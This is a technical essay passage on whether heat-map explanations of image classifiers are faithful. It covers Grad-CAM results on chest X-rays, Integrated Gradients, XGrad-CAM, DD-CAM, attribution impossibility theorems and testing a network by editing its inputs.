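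For each reported finding, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, as opposed to the shoulders or the edge of the image. They then calculated how often a correct report scored higher than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding. These are the results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM:

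| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps didn't help identify the network's errors at NIH or Stanford. In Hanoi they helped a little, but less than the network's confidence did. Combining the maps with confidence didn't help. An error detector fitted at NIH learned that predictions were slightly more often wrong when the map was concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi the opposite was true, so adding the maps made the detector worse there.

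Chapagai and colleagues explain that strong evidence for a disease usually lies in the chest, whether or not the report is correct. If a shadow in the lung looks like pneumonia, the map highlights it, so even a perfectly faithful map may make a false report look convincing.

Their measure only distinguishes the chest from the rest of the image, whereas a radiologist might notice that the bright region lies on a harmless rib. The results therefore rule out a simple automatic check, but an expert reader might still benefit from the maps.

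### Abandon the maps or restrict their use?

Given such results, Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease use a network trained to detect or outline it. They also cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, and that such models need not be less accurate. *MedicalPatchNet* offers some support for the point about accuracy. Its network works patch by patch so that its decisions can be explained, and on the ten CheXlocalize findings it distinguished diseased from healthy cases about as well as a standard network (0.907 against 0.908, where 1 is perfect).

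A detection network is the better tool for showing a doctor where to look, and the doctor can check its outline against the image. But it doesn't explain a separate classifier's answer. A developer who wants to know whether that classifier relies on chest tubes still needs some way to examine it.

The CheXlocalize team is more permissive. It considers heat maps too unreliable to confirm individual clinical decisions, but notes that developers have used them successfully to understand models. It suggests that the maps may be safer to use when the network is confident, because overlap with the correct outlines rose with confidence. But part of that relationship is an artefact, because the team blanked the map whenever the network's probability fell below a cut-off, which made the overlap zero for every missed disease.

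The evidence supports keeping the maps for developers, who can look at many images, form a suspicion and test it by changing the image or the training data. It gives little support for showing a map beside each diagnosis as a safeguard. A doctor looking at one patient's map can't run such tests, and in Jabbour's study even accurate warnings had little effect.

Researchers have changed how they test the maps more than how they use them. Medical papers once tended to print a few convincing examples, whereas *ReViT-RF*, a study of lung tumours, measures how much Grad-CAM maps overlap with radiologists' outlines. This is an improvement, but it treats agreement with the radiologist as proof that the explanation is reliable. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses Grad-CAM as the baseline for testing how well language models that accept images can locate disease.

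Official guidance has changed less. Jabbour noted that regulators had suggested explanations as a protection against biased models before anyone had shown that such explanations work. Chapagai and colleagues point out that international consensus guidance on AI in health care still lists explainability among its six principles. They themselves advise hospitals to adjust the network's thresholds on local patients before using it and then monitor its confidence. At Stanford, the thresholds from NIH caused DenseNet-121 to miss more than 99% of cases of fluid in the lungs, although it still ranked those patients fairly well. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use heat maps at a new hospital.

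## Can any heat map method come with a guarantee?

A proof that a heat map is correct would let doctors and developers rely on it with less checking. HiResCAM has such a proof, but only for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Other remedies cover more networks, and most come with a proof of some property, but none guarantees that the bright areas are the reasons for the network's answer.

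### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients fades a baseline image $x'$ into the photograph $x$ and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method works on almost any network with gradients, without changes to the network. Its map is complete, meaning that the values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This is because adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in height between its ends.

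In the earlier saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, the output rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Averaging the gradient at just five points (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) gives 0.953. The gap comes from using so few points, and a user can detect it because completeness fixes the total in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough for a map.

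Any smooth path from the baseline to the image would also give a complete map. Only such path methods, or averages of them, combine completeness with implementation invariance, sensitivity (b) and linearity, according to a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. The Shapley method, which averages over many paths, also treats such inputs equally but takes far more computation. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, switching on the 10,000 inputs in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

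The guarantee always depends on the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau point out that demanding completeness without naming a baseline leads to a contradiction. The pixel values would have to add up to both the change in score from a black image and the change from a white one, which is impossible if the network scores those two images differently. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the values add up to roughly the score itself. But a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero whatever its role, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, a dog's pure black nose gets zero even if the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report choices such as the baseline along with the map.

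### XGrad-CAM

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) questioned why Grad-CAM should weight each feature map by its plain average gradient, and started instead from two properties, conservation and sensitivity. Conservation requires the heat map's values to add up to the class score. Sensitivity, which they define more strictly than the version given earlier, requires that setting a whole feature map to zero change the score by exactly the total that map adds to the heat map.

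The weights of their method, XGrad-CAM, come close to meeting both conditions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_p \frac{A^k_p}{\sum_q A^k_q}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

This is still an average gradient, but cells with larger activations count for more. It gives each weighted feature map the same total as HiResCAM would, and spreads that total over the cells in proportion to their activations.

Fu and colleagues derived the formula by dropping two terms, one from the biases of later layers and the other from interactions between feature maps. Both were small on average in the last convolutional layers of the networks they checked, but large in earlier layers. This table gives the remaining errors for VGG-16 on ImageNet, as a fraction of the quantity the heat map should match. The confidence drop is the share of the class probability lost after masking the brightest 20% of the map.

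| | Sensitivity error | Conservation error | Confidence drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.469 | 0.021 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.491 | 0.021 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 | 0.484 | 0.735 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 0.494 | 0.022 |

XGrad-CAM takes no more computation than Grad-CAM and comes much closer to satisfying both properties. But Grad-CAM++, which violates them badly, had the largest confidence drop, so a method can do well on a removal test without satisfying the properties. The error figures are also for the map before clipping, which changes the map's total again wherever there are negative values.

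The earlier example with two cells shows that a map can satisfy both properties and still misrepresent a cell's effect on the score. The activations were 4 and 2, the head's weights were 3 and −1, and the score was 10. XGrad-CAM's weight is (4·3 − 2·1)/(4 + 2), or about 1.67, so its map values are about 6.67 and 3.33. Both properties hold exactly, because the map values add up to 10 and removing the feature map would lower the score by 10. But the map gives the second cell a value of 3.33, although that cell lowered the score by 2.

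XGrad-CAM, like Grad-CAM, gives each feature map a single weight. With a pooling head, the two methods produce the same heat map.

### Searching for sufficient evidence

A different kind of guarantee concerns what happens when part of the network's evidence is removed. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, borrowed a search procedure from software debugging, where programmers use it to shrink an input that crashes a program. Instead of a crash, they preserve the network's predicted class:

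1. Run the image through the network and record the predicted class and the last feature maps.
2. Split the feature maps into two groups. Set one group to zero and run the classifier head again.
3. If the predicted class stays the same, discard that group and return to step 2 with the remaining maps. Otherwise restore it and try the next group.
4. If every group turns out to be needed, split the maps into twice as many groups and try again.
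5. Stop when each group is a single feature map and discarding any one of them would change the prediction.

Suppose there are eight feature maps and the prediction needs only maps 2 and 4. The search discards maps 5 to 8 together, then map 1, then map 3.

The remaining set of features is "1-minimal", meaning that it preserves the prediction but would stop doing so if any single feature were removed. It may not be the smallest such set, because finding the smallest is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known for such problems. There may also be several 1-minimal sets, and the order of the tests determines which one the search finds. For example, if a network can recognise a dog by either ear, the search may keep the features of one ear and discard those of the other.

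For networks with a pooling head, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each feature map only once. They say it gives the same guarantee, but it can fail. Suppose maps A and B each add 2 to the lead of "cat" over "dog", and map C subtracts 3, so "cat" leads by 1. When the search tests A and then B, removing either would put "dog" ahead, so it keeps both. Removing C raises the lead to 4, so the search drops C. It ends with A and B, although either alone would now keep "cat" ahead. Repeating the pass until no more maps can be removed would restore the guarantee but take more computation.

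The guarantee is also about feature maps, not places in the image. To draw a heat map, DD-CAM weights each remaining feature map by how far the class score drops without it, then adds up the weighted maps. Each feature map again gets a single weight, so a bright cell may have had no effect on the score. In a vision transformer, the search discards image patches instead. This ties the result to positions, although the patches have already exchanged information in earlier layers.

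The prediction counts as preserved as long as the same class ranks first. Its probability may fall sharply, and the search may discard evidence for "boxer" along with evidence for "tiger cat". The remaining set is therefore enough to produce the same answer, but it leaves out evidence that counted against that answer.

On three VGG networks, DD-CAM took 1.83 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.011. On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's overlap with radiologists' boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.060 for Grad-CAM. The guarantee doesn't explain this large improvement in locating disease, because a set of feature maps can be sufficient without overlapping the diseased area.

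Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide the image into 64 regions and look for a fixed number of them that best support the network's answer when the rest are hidden. There are more than 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64, so their method, TRACE, tries random choices and gradually favours regions that appear in the best ones. It returns the best mask it finds, which Gu and colleagues say is not a certified optimum. The mask's score is still measured directly, because the network has been run on the image with that exact mask. As in other removal tests, the score depends on what fills the hidden regions.

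### Networks with exact maps

Another option is to build the network so that its score is a sum over locations. A pooling head does this for the cells of the last convolutional layer. Fu and colleagues prove that in any ReLU network, the score equals the sum of a layer's activations times their gradients, plus terms from the biases of later layers. With a pooling head, the only such term for the last convolutional layer is the final layer's bias.

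To get exact values for parts of the image itself, a network can cut the image into $P$ separate patches, score each with the same smaller network $g$, and average the scores:

$$s = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} g(x_p)$$

Nothing outside a patch can affect that patch's score. Replacing the patch with another changes the total by exactly $(g(\text{new}) - g(\text{old}))/P$, so the map makes a prediction that anyone can test. The map doesn't show which pixels in the patch mattered, or whether darkening a shadow there would raise or lower the score.

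The drawback is that a network that only averages patch scores can't learn to compare measurements that span distant parts of an image, such as the widths of the heart and chest. MedicalPatchNet's results on chest X-rays suggest that this limitation can have little effect on performance. Anyone who already uses an ordinary network would also have to train a new one, and the exact map would explain only the new network's answers.

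### What a complete map leaves open

A proof that a map's values add up to the score doesn't guarantee that a reader will draw the right conclusion from the map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this formally in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

The theorem concerns a hypothetical user who sees only the value that a method gives to an input. From that value, the user has to choose between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when the input changes by up to $\delta$, for example that brightening a pixel raises the score or that it lowers it. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular tool based on the Shapley method, have both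 properties.

The first assumption is that the input can vary around its current value and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. The second is that the possible networks are varied enough to include any local behaviour the user might ask about, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

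Under these assumptions, every rule for choosing between the hypotheses satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Here, specificity is how often the rule accepts one hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is how often it accepts the other when that one is true. Each is measured on the network where the rule does worst. No rule can beat a coin toss, which scores ½ + ½ = 1.

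The proof keeps the network's behaviour near the image fixed and changes the function further away so that the attribution takes any desired value. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel, whose brightness is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The user wants to know how the score changes as the brightness varies between 0.7 and 0.9. In each of these four networks, straight lines connect the scores shown.

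| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | raises the score |
| Network B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | lowers the score |
| Network C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Network D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | raises the score |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Networks A, B and C therefore get the same value despite behaving differently, while A and D behave identically near the image and get different values. A positive value doesn't mean that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a value of zero doesn't mean that the pixel has no effect on the score.

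The plain gradient is 1, −1, 0 and 1 for these networks, so the user can answer their question in every case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided the changes to that input are small enough. Larger changes can move the input to a part of the curve with a different slope.

People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. But the effects of a criterion that helps in some combinations and harms in others can also average out to zero.

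The theorem limits what a user can infer from a method that is complete and linear. Other researchers have misdescribed it. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. A 2026 paper on feature rankings says it shows that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both properties.

It is also a worst-case result, and trained networks might be easier to interpret than the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on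 tables of data, but it was no better than guessing on the three image datasets. The image experiments are weaker evidence about how heat maps perform in ordinary use, because they tested single pixels and most people look at bright regions.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation

Neither Grad-CAM nor guided backpropagation is complete in general, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but that doesn't make them more reliable. Guided backpropagation can be wrong even about how a small change to a pixel affects the score, which is what the gradient measures. In the toy network at the start, it gave a pixel a value of +2 although brightening that pixel lowered the score.

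In the special case of Grad-CAM with a pooling head, the map's values before clipping, once rescaled, add up to the score minus the bias. But the head is a linear function of the feature maps, which breaks the assumption about varied behaviour. Increasing all of a cell's activations by 10% changes the score by exactly 10% of the cell's value. A user can therefore draw correct conclusions about cells from this map, though not about pixels. This guarantee depends on the head being linear, because completeness alone would not provide it.

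### Rankings that survive retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which applies to rankings of features across retrained models. Their typical features are columns in a table, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit application. Each feature has one importance value for the whole model, not a separate value for each decision. They define three properties of a ranking:

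- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the former more importance.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training could have produced.
- Complete: it decides every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with values adding up to a score.

When two features, such as income and debt ratio, are strongly correlated, a model can predict about equally well by relying on either. Training from different random starting points can then produce some models that rely more on income and others that rely more on the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, and it is the proof's only assumption. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say income above the debt ratio. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep that order for every model, so it isn't faithful to the models that rely more on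 the debt ratio.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer. They also found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are interchangeable, their order differs between retrained models half the time. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance values over 25 or more models and accepting ties.

This theorem depends mainly on its definition of stability. If two models rely on different features, faithful rankings must differ, so the result is not an objection to a map that explains one particular network. For example, a dog's two ears usually appear together in photographs, so two networks trained on the same photographs could rely on different ears. Their heat maps could then both be correct even though they differ.

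The theorem matters more to someone who uses a map to learn about the world. If a researcher concludes from one network's maps that a disease appears in a certain part of the lung, they may get a different answer after retraining the network. Averaging over many networks would help with that question, but the result would no longer explain the single network a hospital uses.

### Testing the network directly

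Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that questions about a network are unanswerable. Once a user has stated a question precisely, running the network on altered inputs can answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when one input changes by up to $\delta$. The user tries $n$ random changes and reports a dependence if any of them moves the output far enough. If the output's slope never exceeds $L$, they prove that such a test can avoid false alarms entirely and detect a real dependence with probability

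$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that can all change at once, such as a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this test is impractical for whole images. The test also requires a limit on the slope, which can be hard to establish for a trained network. If the slope could reach 10, a single pixel would need 57 runs.

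Most practical questions are narrower. To check whether a network relies on a hospital tag, as in the earlier experiment with hand X-rays, a developer only has to paste the tag onto scans without one and run the network once more on each. With 500 randomly chosen scans, the measured share of changed answers has a margin of error of at most about 4.4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. That guarantee holds for any network, including one with a nonlinear head, and the test doesn't require access to the network's gradients.

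The result applies only to the edit and the kind of scan tested. A network that ignores the pasted tag might still respond to a tag from another hospital. A clumsy paste could also change the network's answer by making the scan look unnatural, which the developer can check for by pasting a blank label of the same size in the same place.
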